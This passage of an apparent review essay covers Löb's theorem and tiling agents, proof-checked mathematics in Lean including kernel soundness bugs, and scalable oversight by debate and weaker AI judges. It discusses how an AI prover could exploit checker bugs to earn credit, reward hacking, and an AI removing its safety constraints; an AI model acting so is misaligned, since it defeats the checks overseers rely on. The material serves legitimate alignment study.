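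**Disjunctive trust.** M can prove "A or Prov(A)" without proving either half. For example, T proves "Con(T) or Prov(Con(T))", because an inconsistent T would prove everything, including Con(T). But if T is sound, it proves neither Con(T) nor Prov(Con(T)). In such a case M is not permitted to act on the disjunction, even though a proof of either half would permit the action.

M would derive falsehoods if it took the simpler approach of ignoring the word "provable" altogether. For example, PA proves "if PA proves Con(PA), then PA proves 0 = 1". Deleting "PA proves" from both halves leaves "if Con(PA), then 0 = 1", which means that PA is inconsistent.

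### Building successors with weaker theories

An assistant that only reports proofs is the easy case. If M instead builds a successor that acts on its own, M must show in advance that everything the successor will ever do is safe, which requires blanket endorsement. The direct remedy is to give the successor a weaker theory whose soundness M can prove.

Let T₀ be PA, and let each later theory add uniform reflection for the one before it, so that T₁ is T₀ plus "whatever T₀ proves is true". (We can leave out the axioms about the surroundings.) An agent that uses T₃ can approve one that uses T₂:

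1. The successor acts only when it has proved in T₂ that the action is safe. Its program shows this.
2. Whatever T₂ proves is true. This is one of the things T₃ adds.
3. So whatever the successor does is safe.

The successor can approve an agent with T₁ in the same way, and that agent can approve one with T₀.

To see what each generation loses, suppose the agents' job is to run programs, and a program is safe to run only if it halts on every input. Programs for the fast-growing functions f_α make good test cases. The ordinals ε1, ε2 and ε3 are the next three solutions of ω^α = α after ε0.

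| Agent's theory | Test programs it may run | Successors it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| T₃ | f_α for every α below ε3 | Agents with T₂, T₁ or T₀ |
| T₂ | f_α for every α below ε2 | Agents with T₁ or T₀ |
| T₁ | f_α for every α below ε1 | Agents with T₀ |
| T₀ (PA) | f_α for every α below ε0 | None with all of PA |

The great-grandchild may have a much faster processor than the first agent, but it must refuse jobs that its ancestors would have accepted. It can still build a successor that uses a finite part of PA, since PA proves such parts sound, but this only delays the end of the chain of successors.

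Starting at a higher level doesn't prevent the decline. An agent whose theory combines T₀, T₁, T₂ and all the other finite levels can choose a successor at level one million, but the chain then reaches PA in at most a million steps. Labelling the levels with larger ordinals gives the agents more freedom to choose the chain's length, but the chain still ends because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

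### Theories that each vouch for the next, without end

The decline would stop if there were an endless sequence of theories, all containing PA, in which each proves the soundness of the next. The obvious attempt defines the nth theory as PA plus "whatever theory n + 1 proves is true". Stiennon's *Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined* presents a proof by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that exactly one sequence fits such a definition, even though it looks circular.

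Every theory in this sequence is inconsistent. Let Z be the statement that at least one of them is consistent. Each theory proves that the next is consistent, so each theory proves Z. If Z is true, then some consistent theory containing PA proves Z, so PA + Z is consistent. PA can carry out this argument, so PA + Z proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, PA + Z is therefore inconsistent, which means that PA refutes Z.

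Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found a sequence that avoids the collapse, in which each theory is consistent and proves the next one sound. But Fallenstein points out in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that the theories are unsound. A simple example shows how this is possible. Let κ be the smallest number that codes a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, there is no such number, but PA can't prove that. Let K_n be PA plus the assumptions that κ exists and that everything proved by T_(κ−n), a theory from the ladder T₀, T₁, T₂, …, is true.

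- K_n proves that K_(n+1) is sound. If κ exists, a calculation can find it, so T_(κ−n) proves everything K_(n+1) does. And K_n assumes that T_(κ−n) is sound.
- K_n is consistent if ZFC is. ZFC plus "ZFC is inconsistent" is then consistent too, and it proves all the axioms of K_n.

An agent that uses K_n reasons as if there were κ − n levels below it, and its successor reasons as if there were one fewer. The agents never reach the bottom because κ, the number they count down from, doesn't exist.

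This has practical consequences, which Yudkowsky illustrated with the procrastination paradox. A button must be pressed at some time, and it doesn't matter when. A new agent takes over each day. It may leave the button alone if it can prove that a later agent will press it, and otherwise it must press the button itself. On day n the agent reasons as follows:

1. Tomorrow's agent will either press the button or prove that some later agent will.
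2. Whatever tomorrow's agent proves is true.
3. Either way, a later agent will press the button, so I can leave it alone.

The same short argument works every day, so nobody ever presses the button, although every agent has proved that somebody will. A deadline removes the paradox. If someone must press the button within a hundred days, the agents can use the sound theories T₁₀₀ down to T₀, and the last agent has no later agent to rely on.

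Whether sound theories can form an endless sequence depends on how much each must prove about the next.

- If each has only to prove the next one consistent, there is such a sequence. Fallenstein constructed it with Paul Christiano.
- A theory is 2-consistent if every theorem of the form "there is an x such that for every y, R(x, y)", with R checkable, is true. According to Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, no program can list an endless sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories in which each proves the next one 2-consistent. For sequences that no program can list, they find that the answer depends partly on how one defines the sequence in arithmetic.
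- *An incompleteness theorem via ordinal analysis* (2021) considers Π¹₁ sentences, which begin with "for every set of numbers X" and have no other quantifiers over sets. If all the theories prove only true sentences of this kind, and each proves that the next does too, there is no endless sequence at all, with or without a program to list it. (The theories must contain a certain part of second-order arithmetic and have definitions that are not too complicated.)

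The 2-consistency result has a short proof, similar to the one about Z. Suppose a program lists such a sequence, S₀, S₁, S₂, …, and let D be the statement that such a sequence exists. The claim that each theory from S₁ onwards proves the next one 2-consistent is a true Π2 sentence. A 2-consistent theory stays consistent when we add true Π2 sentences, so S₀ plus this claim is consistent. S₀ also proves that S₁ is 2-consistent, so the enlarged theory proves D. Hence D implies that PA + D is consistent, so D is false by Gödel's second theorem.

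In Fallenstein's sequence of sound theories, an agent that can prove its successor's theory consistent can accept the successor's universal checkable theorems. These can include "This machine will never exceed 90 degrees," if the machine is a program or a simulation that one can check step by step, but not "Somebody will eventually press the button." The endless trust that the sequence supports is therefore better suited to avoiding harm than to getting something done.

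### Keeping the same rule at every step

The remaining proposals from this period are meant to let every agent use the same written criterion. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, builds on an earlier proof that some proof-based agents can approve similar successors if they can prove a few convenient facts about their environment. He shows that causal graphs (diagrams of how events influence each other) provide one such environment if they have a certain structure.

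Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar worked in HOL, a form of higher-order logic that several proof checkers use. Assuming a suitable large cardinal, one can construct a model of HOL inside HOL and prove that every theorem of HOL holds in it. Their technique, model polymorphism, uses a hierarchy of these models, with a variable t for the number of levels. The agent must prove that a successor is safe for every t for which the hierarchy has t levels. To do this, it uses one level of its own to show that the successor's theorems hold in the levels below. The criterion looks the same in every generation because t is a variable, but each act of trust still uses up a level that the large cardinal axioms have to supply.

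Nobody seems to have turned this into a working self-modifying system. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published comments from a reviewer who noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had formalized a proof system but apparently had no executable checker for it in HOL. The reviewer called the project high-risk and high-reward. MIRI agreed, and said that rough edges in HOL had slowed Kumar's follow-on work.

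Weaver changes the logic instead. He adds a predicate □ for "assertible", meaning that a sentence has a perfect rational justification, whether or not that justification is a derivation in some fixed theory. □ obeys intuitionistic logic and distributes over "and", "or" and "for every". The axiom A → □A makes any true sentence assertible, but the reverse, □A → A, is not an axiom. Adding it would lead to a contradiction for a sentence N that is equivalent to "N is not assertible". If N holds, then □N follows from the axiom and not-□N from N itself, so N is false. With □N → N, we could then infer that N is not assertible. That is equivalent to N, so N would also be true.

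Weaver starts with a theory S that contains PA, then adds □ with its axioms and one more axiom stating that all the others are assertible. The new theory, S□, proves by ordinary induction on the length of derivations that all its theorems are assertible. He then gives agents a box rule, under which □A permits any action that A permits. This rule handles all four cases. For example, "A or Prov(A)" implies "□A or □A", which is □A. If T proves A(n) for every n, then each A(n) is assertible, so "for every n, A(n)" is assertible too.

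The designers still have to trust S. Weaver proves that if S is sound, no false sentence of arithmetic is provably assertible in S□, but this can fail if S is only consistent. For example, when S is PA plus "PA is inconsistent", S□ proves □(0 = 1), and the box rule then permits everything that any sentence could permit. This S□ also proves that all its own theorems are assertible, so such a proof is not evidence that S is a good theory.

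For successors that act by themselves, Weaver needs numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … with κᵢ = κᵢ₊₁ + 1. Agent i may act once it has proved that the action makes "the goal is reached" true with κᵢ boxes in front, where each box means "it is assertible that". If agent 1 activates agent 2, it knows only that agent 2's criterion is assertible. This adds one box to the κ₂ boxes in that criterion, which gives the κ₁ boxes that agent 1 needs. No natural numbers satisfy all these equations, because the sequence would decrease forever, but any finite collection of the equations is satisfiable, so adding them all creates no contradiction. Weaver admits that the solution is nonstandard and doubts that a standard one exists.

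### Löb-safe logics

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, asks which logics of knowledge and belief lead to Löb's theorem. The proof above still works if "the agent believes" replaces "T proves", as long as four conditions hold:

- The language contains sentences that refer to themselves, like L.
- The agent believes what follows by modus ponens from its beliefs.
- The agent believes every theorem of the logic.
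- If the agent believes something, it believes that it believes it.

The standard logic of belief satisfies the last three conditions and includes the axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. So the logic proves "if the agent believes 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and the agent believes this too. By Löb's theorem, the agent believes 0 = 1. Ahrenbach argues that something other than self-reference must be at fault, because people and advanced machines can understand self-referential sentences.

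His two Löb-safe logics drop the last condition, so an agent may believe something without believing that it does. In one of them, the agent believes a sentence only if, as far as it can tell, it might know that sentence. Löb's proof then fails at its third step.

But a different paradox makes both logics inconsistent once self-referential sentences are allowed. Both logics keep the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true, and the rule that the agent knows every theorem. Let D be the sentence "the agent does not know D". If the agent knew D, then D would be true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent doesn't know D. This proves D, so by the rule the agent knows D, which is a contradiction. David Kaplan and Richard Montague published a paradox of this kind in 1960, and it doesn't use the condition that Ahrenbach drops. Ahrenbach's proof that the logics are sound covers only versions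 without such sentences.

The approach would not help M in any case. M's conclusions are the theorems of T, and any T with enough arithmetic proves that Prov(A) implies Prov(Prov(A)). M's designers can't drop that condition without changing what M is.

### From proof to expected utility

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for agents that reason with probabilities. This removed an obstacle to such agents trusting their successors, but it didn't show that they do. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches several theorems that show such trust. In that paper, an agent trusts another, which may be its own later self, if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other given the chance.

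Many ordinary agents fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor is about to flip a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, an agent that would pay on heads can expect to gain $45 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that maximizes its expected gain from that point on will refuse. Such an agent would therefore want to rewrite itself before the flip so that it would pay.

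Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids this by choosing the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance. One version, UDT 1.1, chooses a whole policy at once, with a response to every possible observation. If only outward behaviour affects the outcome, rewriting oneself to behave in some way is worth the same as behaving that way without the rewrite, so an agent using UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying because a single calculation has settled everything, so no part of the agent has to trust another.

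UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time, without knowing what it will choose elsewhere. It can therefore fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a button twice, with no memory of the first press, and gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press red, it presses red too. One could simply assume that such problems never arise, but then the assumption does nearly all the work. The main theorem uses five more specific assumptions:

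- **Limited self-modification:** each act of rewriting fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and can't force further rewriting.
- **Fine-grained fairness:** forcing a response is worth exactly as much as giving the same response freely.
- **Faith in joint argmax:** consider the best pair of actions for two situations. The agent expects at least as much from leaving the second action to "whatever belongs to the best pair" as from naming it.
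- **Action coordination:** the agent is certain that the action it will judge best in the other situation belongs to the best pair.
- **Knowledge of decision procedure:** the agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, though it may not know what UDT 1.0 will recommend.

Fairness implies that no act of rewriting is worth more than the best pair of actions. The two assumptions about the best pair imply that the agent can do as well by leaving the second action to its later judgement. Since it knows it will use that judgement anyway, it gains nothing by rewriting itself.

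This agent only needs to expect its later conclusions to be good, whereas M must prove that they are true. Even so, the assumption that it can do this, called "faith in joint argmax", is demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the assumption by allowing the agent's estimate to be wrong by some amount ε. The proof then shows that no rewrite looks more than ε better than not rewriting. For the incentive to rewrite to disappear as the agent learns, the error must shrink to zero uniformly across all possible rewrites.

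The agent also needs probabilities for the results of its own calculations. Demski and colleagues want to use logical induction for this, but a logical inductor's early prices can be almost arbitrary, and UDT relies on them. They offer only conjectures about how to fix this, and say that tiling theorems need much more work before they can be a source of practical advice.

Even a perfected theorem would guarantee less than the word "trust" suggests. The theorems exclude only a strict preference, so the agent may still be indifferent between rewriting itself and leaving itself alone. An agent with terrible goals can also be just as content with its later self as one with good goals. Stability is still worth having once the goals are right. The research proposal *Seeking Collaborators* argues that we are in effect fighting any AI that would remove its safety constraints given the chance, even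 if we never plan to give it that chance.

### Whether real agents reason like this

Critics of this research object that nothing in the real world resembles M. People make plans that depend on their own future judgement without proving that their judgement is sound. Today's AI systems don't derive the safety of an action from axioms before they take it either. If an obstacle exists only for agents that require formal proof, the critics see little reason to expect it to affect other agents.

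Defenders answer that informal confidence may be enough for one decision but fail over a long series. Suppose each self-modification has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting an agent's goals, independently of the others. After a million modifications, the chance that the goals are intact is about 37%, and after a billion it is practically zero. Defenders know of no method except formal proof that could make the risk per step small enough. This is a good reason to want proofs about self-modifying systems, but a proof is only as reliable as its axioms, and if T is unsound, every generation would be exposed to the same errors.

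*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed. The theorem can help such agents cooperate. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. Let A be "both cooperate". If A is provable, each program can find the proof it is looking for, so both cooperate. Hence Prov(A) → A is provable, and by Löb's theorem so is A. With Critch's version, the argument also works for programs that search for proofs only up to some large enough limit.

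Machines that must prove things before they change themselves may also be getting more practical. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues that advances in program verification and large language models make it worth revisiting programs that modify themselves while running. If every modification must come with a proof, one can prove properties of the whole system even though its code keeps changing.

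Such a system can avoid the obstacle from Löb's theorem by proving something weaker about its successor. A comment on an online walkthrough of the tiling agents paper suggests that, instead of proving that the successor's actions will be safe, M could prove only that the successor will never act without a proof in T that the action is safe, and that it will build only successors that obey the same restriction. Because this is a fact about the successor's program, M can prove it without assuming that T is sound. The chain can then go on forever without the agents' logic getting weaker. But the commenter also notes that no agent in the chain can ever improve its basic logic. The designers have to choose T at the start, and if any of its theorems about safety are false, every agent in the chain is free to act on them.

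## A weak checker for a strong prover

M can check an assistant's derivation line by line without endorsing the assistant, so Löb's theorem is no obstacle. This holds even if the assistant is far cleverer than M and found the derivation by methods M has no reason to trust.

Checking a derivation in T doesn't require accepting T. PRA can calculate whether a given number codes a derivation of A in T, even if T is ZFC with large cardinals. But the calculation shows only that T proves A, and concluding that A is true still takes some trust in T.

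### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

Mathematicians now rely on this arrangement for proofs that no person has read. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It says that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, have real part 1/2. On 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge published a proof that he had found by working with Anthropic's model Claude. As Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out, there was no paper, only source code for the proof checker Lean. The code is 17 million lines long. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof is correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

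In Lean every statement is a type, and its proofs are the members of that type. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns proofs of A into proofs of B, so modus ponens is function application. To check a proof, a program called the kernel computes the proof's type and compares it with the statement. Mistakes in the rest of Lean, which helps people and AI systems write proofs, cannot make a false theorem pass as long as the kernel is correct.

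*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the checks on the first day. The exported proof takes up 62 gigabytes. A kernel called nanoda, written independently in another programming language, accepted it after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another kernel, con-leche, accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in just over three minutes. An older version of con-leche gave no verdict because it didn't support one of the types in the proof. The theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, which are a form of the axiom of choice, the principle that equivalent statements are equal, and a principle for treating related objects as equal.

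These checks establish that Lean's theory proves a particular formal sentence. To conclude that the Riemann hypothesis is true, one must also believe three things:

- The formal sentence says what Riemann meant.
- The kernels have no bug that let a bad proof through.
- Lean's theory is consistent.

For many theorems consistency would not be enough, and one would need some degree of soundness. The Riemann hypothesis is a fortunate case. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias proved that it is equivalent to an inequality about whole numbers. Let σ(n) be the sum of the divisors of n, and let Hₙ be 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The hypothesis is true exactly if, for every n from 1 upwards,

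σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) · ln Hₙ

For n = 12 the left side is 28 and the right side is about 28.3. If the inequality failed for some n, a calculation would show it, so the claim behaves like a universal sentence whose instances can each be checked. Lean's theory contains enough analysis to prove the equivalence, so its consistency suffices to rule out a counterexample.

That is still a lot to assume. Lean's theory is as strong as ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, so someone who accepts ZFC but not those cardinals can't tell from the kernel's output alone whether ZFC proves the hypothesis.

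### Whether the sentence is the right one

No kernel can tell whether a formal sentence says what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives an example that looks like Fermat's last theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. This slip is harmless in one way, since nobody can prove the sentence. A slip that makes a sentence too easy to prove is more dangerous. If nothing satisfies a theorem's hypotheses, the kernel will correctly accept a trivial proof.

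The Riemann hypothesis did not have this problem. Mathlib's version says that if ζ(s) = 0 for a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described this formal statement in a journal article, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. To check that Alpöge had proved this statement, volunteers wrote a short file that contains it and imports only Mathlib, and two independent programs compared the file with his theorem.

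Other theorems are much harder to state. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them written by AI, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. He says the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. A garbled definition would probably have made the theorem false, so the proof does count as evidence for the statement, but this evidence is much weaker than the kernel's evidence that the proof is correct.

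Sometimes the Lean code doesn't prove a paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of the 290 doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, the code proves only one of the corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with a Lean proof" could easily assume that the main theorem had been checked.

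### Bugs in the kernel

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. According to the conjecture, you eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number N if you keep replacing N with N/2 when it is even and with 3N + 1 when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that when the kernel processed certain nested definitions, it dropped some parameters before checking them, and an expression hidden there could make it accept a proof of anything. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, Lean's counterpart of 0 = 1. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of his report.

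Nanoda did check those parameters, but an unrelated bug of its own made it accept the hidden expression. The developers had fixed that bug a week earlier, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof.

Lawrence Paulson, who built much of the rival system Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel missed. He would rather keep kernels small. In set theory and simple type theory, inductive definitions and recursive functions can be derived from a few basic principles, and mistakes in the derivations can't produce contradictions. Lean's kernel has such features built in, and the bug was there.

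De Moura's report, published two days later, weakens the first point. An OpenAI researcher had used an AI system to look for further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one the system found. An exploit that gets past two kernels needs two different bugs, which is less likely but, as the Collatz case shows, still possible, particularly if the prover is looking for bugs. If an AI system gets credit whenever the kernel accepts its proof, exploiting a bug might be easier than proving the theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not seen an AI agent try this without being asked to. But models have become very good at finding such bugs, so a checker that was reliable enough for human mathematicians may not be reliable enough for a much stronger prover.

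### Proving a checker correct

The obvious remedy is to prove that the checker works. Let K be a checker for a theory T. K never accepts a proof of a contradiction if two things are true:

- K accepts only correct derivations in T.
- T is consistent.

The claim that K accepts only correct derivations doesn't imply that T is consistent, so Gödel's second theorem doesn't prevent T from proving it. The theorem does prevent T from proving Con(T), so if K accepts every correct derivation, a full proof that K never accepts a derivation of a contradiction must use assumptions that T lacks.

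John Harrison ran into this limit in *Towards Self-verification of HOL Light* (2006). HOL Light is a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL), with a kernel of only about 400 lines. Harrison used HOL Light to study its own kernel and proved two results:

HOL without the axiom of infinity is consistent (proved in HOL)

HOL is consistent (proved in HOL + I)

I is an added axiom that provides a very large type. Without the axiom of infinity, one can interpret every type of HOL as a finite set, and HOL can construct a collection of finite sets big enough for all of them. With the axiom of infinity, the collection must contain an infinite set and, for any two of its members, the set of all functions from one to the other. HOL can take any finite number of steps towards such a collection, but if HOL is consistent, it can't prove that the whole collection exists, because it would then prove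 its own consistency. With I added, HOL can prove that the collection exists.

Harrison's detailed model of the kernel left out the rules for introducing new definitions. The proof for Candle, a later version of HOL Light, covers those rules and extends to the machine code. Paulson calls Candle "the ultimate" choice for people whose main concern is soundness.

Lean needs stronger assumptions because it has an infinite sequence of universes (types of types). Mario Carneiro interpreted them in set theory using inaccessible cardinals. Any derivation uses only finitely many universes, so a contradiction in Lean would give a contradiction in ZFC plus n inaccessible cardinals, for some n.

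That proof was about the theory behind an earlier version of Lean. *Lean4Lean* is about the program. In it, Carneiro wrote a new kernel in Lean itself and set out to prove that it follows the theory. He also reports an error in a lemma from his earlier work. Its proof needed a measure of complexity to grow only to the larger of i and j, but it can grow to i + j. The consistency result still holds because another argument avoids the lemma, but two properties he needs for verifying the kernel are conjectures again.

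The verification attempt had already exposed a bug in Lean's official kernel. To save time, the kernel stores a summary of each expression, including whether it contains variables. If an expression was nested about 16 million levels deep, the summary overflowed. The program printed an error message and carried on with the value 0, which meant "no variables". One could use this to prove that two different universes are equal, and from that derive a contradiction. Carneiro found the bug because he couldn't prove that the summary was always right, and he worked backwards from the failed proof to an exploit.

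When he wrote the paper, he had verified the main type-checking functions but not the treatment of inductive types, which is where the Collatz bug was. His kernel had the same bug, carried over from the official one. According to de Moura, finishing the verification would have revealed it.

MetaRocq is a similar project for Rocq (formerly Coq), the proof assistant Bryce and Goré used to check Gentzen's proof. It also uncovered a bug in the system it was verifying. Its correctness proof assumes that computations in Rocq's theory always finish, and proving such a claim generally requires assumptions about as strong as proving consistency does. Carneiro couldn't make the same assumption because some computations in Lean's theory are known to run forever, so his kernel gives up after a fixed number of nested calls. This is safe because it can only make the kernel reject a good proof. In Sutherland's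 log, five of the 175,187 files in the Riemann proof hit a limit of this kind and passed after he raised it.

After the Collatz bug, Joachim Breitner didn't want to wait for Lean4Lean. He first tried to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in a simple system of set theory. This would have applied output checking to the checker itself, so users could have verified a certificate for each proof instead of trusting the program in general. The checker worked for a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use. He then supervised Claude in writing con-leche and proving it correct once and for all. According to De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), the theorem is that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, which assumes that the set theory is consistent.

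| Project | What the proof covers | What it assumes beyond the verified logic |
|---|---|---|
| Harrison's HOL Light proof | A model of the kernel, without definitions | A larger type than HOL can prove to exist |
| Candle | The whole kernel, down to machine code | A set-theoretic universe large enough for HOL |
| MetaRocq | A checker for Rocq's core theory | That computations in the theory always finish |
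| Lean4Lean (as published) | The main type-checking functions | Unproved properties of Lean's typing rules |
| con-leche | The checking algorithm | The consistency of a set theory that can model Lean |

### What such a verification is worth

Anyone who doubts Lean's axioms has at least as much reason to doubt the set theory behind con-leche's proof, so the proof gives them as little reassurance as the ZFC proof of Con(PA) gave Voevodsky. But every bug described above was a programming mistake, and a proof in a strong metatheory is a good way to rule those out.

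If K always stops, "K never accepts a proof of a contradiction" is a universal checkable sentence, so a consistent metatheory can't prove it if it is false, even with large cardinal axioms. The same is true of the claim that a counter never overflows.

Suppose a mathematician thinks there is a 1% chance that a kernel bug has let a bad proof through, and a 0.1% chance that the set theory is inconsistent. (These figures are invented.) A verified kernel can remove most of the 1% but doesn't change the 0.1%. For most users of Lean, a kernel bug is the larger risk, and verification reduces it.

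Some of the practical risk remains. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program may have bugs, so Breitner also had AI translate it into Rust, with a proof that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler is unlikely to also be in Rust's. The checking is also circular, because con-leche is supposed to guard against bugs in the official kernel, but the official kernel checked con-leche's proof. And Claude worked on both that proof and the Riemann hypothesis. However, nanoda, which has a different author, accepted the Riemann proof independently, so a shared mistake would have had to get past it too.

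Checking also settled only one of the two kinds of doubt about Quine's set theory NF. Randall Holmes had claimed since 2010 to have a proof that NF is consistent, and *New Foundations is consistent* describes how Lean verified the difficult part. Mathematicians who had worried about a mistake in the argument could stop worrying. Someone who suspects that strong set theories are inconsistent learned only that Lean's theory proves Con(NF).

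### Claims that come without proofs

Output checking protects people only when there is a proof to check. Of the 722 papers in OpenAI's release, around 45% came with some Lean code. The authors have since withdrawn three of the papers that had none because of a sign error. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

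Even a checkable proof can be too big for most people to check. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's last theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and the company had to lend him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. According to de Moura, some mathematicians are proposing libraries of more than a billion lines, and the present way of using external checkers won't work at that size.

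Much of what people want from an AI system has no formal statement, so no kernel can check that a medical recommendation is sound or that a research plan is sensible. M has a related problem with a successor that acts on its own. M can check each derivation the successor sends back, but if M checks every action before the successor takes it, the successor cannot act faster than M can check.

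## Chains of AI overseers of differing strength

When no kernel can check an AI system's work, developers often have another model judge it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, call it natural to train each new model with its predecessor as the judge. If developers keep doing this, confidence in the newest model will depend on a chain of weaker ones. Research on how weaker overseers can supervise stronger systems is called scalable oversight.

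These overseers are neural networks that learned from data, and unlike the machine M, they don't derive their conclusions from axioms. A few theorems still apply to them, but most lessons from consistency proofs apply only by analogy.

### Three kinds of link

A model can certify a weaker model or check a stronger model's answers. A model may also be safe only if another model is safe.

| Link | What one must already trust | Where that trust comes from | Counterpart in logic |
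|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger model vouches for a weaker one | The stronger model's judgement | Its record on questions with known answers | ZFC proves that PA is consistent |
| A weaker model checks a stronger one's answers | The checker, and that false answers rarely come with arguments good enough to fool it | Tests in which the experimenters know the right answers | Lean's kernel checks a proof that an AI system found |
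| One model is safe if another is | The other model, and the "if" | For the first model in the chain, people's own checks; for the "if", experiments | PRA proves that ZFC + CH is consistent if ZF is |

The results in the last column are theorems, but matching them with kinds of oversight is an analogy.

The analogy is helpful when a stronger system vouches for a weaker one. ZFC would prove that PA is consistent even if PA were not. A strong model can likewise approve a weaker model's mistakes because it makes the same ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured this on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They used the most accurate model from each company as a judge and scored other models by how often their answers matched the judge's. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own company, because a shared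 wrong answer counted as right. They underrated more accurate models, whose correct answers they sometimes marked wrong.

The analogy between theories and AI models is misleading for conditional links, which show that a stronger model is safe if a weaker one is. Developers want such links when they build a chain upwards. The corresponding proof for theories is often impossible, as with PRA and PA, because the stronger theory assumes more. But an AI model can be stronger than its predecessor just because it is faster or has had more training. No theorem prevents the stronger model from being as reliable as its predecessor, so only experiments can show whether it is.

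### Debate before a weaker judge

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Each debater is meant to expose flaws that the judge would have missed. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer.

People do seem to benefit from debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement about an unfamiliar topic in science or technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and another copy defended a false one. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, though a single judge was still wrong about two times in five. Consultancy made no significant difference. Weighted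 voting among several people reached 65.3%.

Debate had mixed results with AI judges. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation. They tested five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge, on programming problems and visual puzzles. One copy of the strong model proposed a solution and another, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. In three pairings the critic helped, mainly because the judge approved fewer wrong solutions (a reduction of 7 to 10 percentage points). In those pairings two things were true:

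- The critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.
- The judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check.

In the other two pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge. Once the judge had the critic's opinion, it did much less checking and summarized that opinion instead, moving from output checking towards blanket endorsement. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the three successful ones also involved the most capable models.

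The best format may depend on the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI consultants settle their differences step by step instead of trying to win. This method beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but did slightly worse than debate with two stronger judges.

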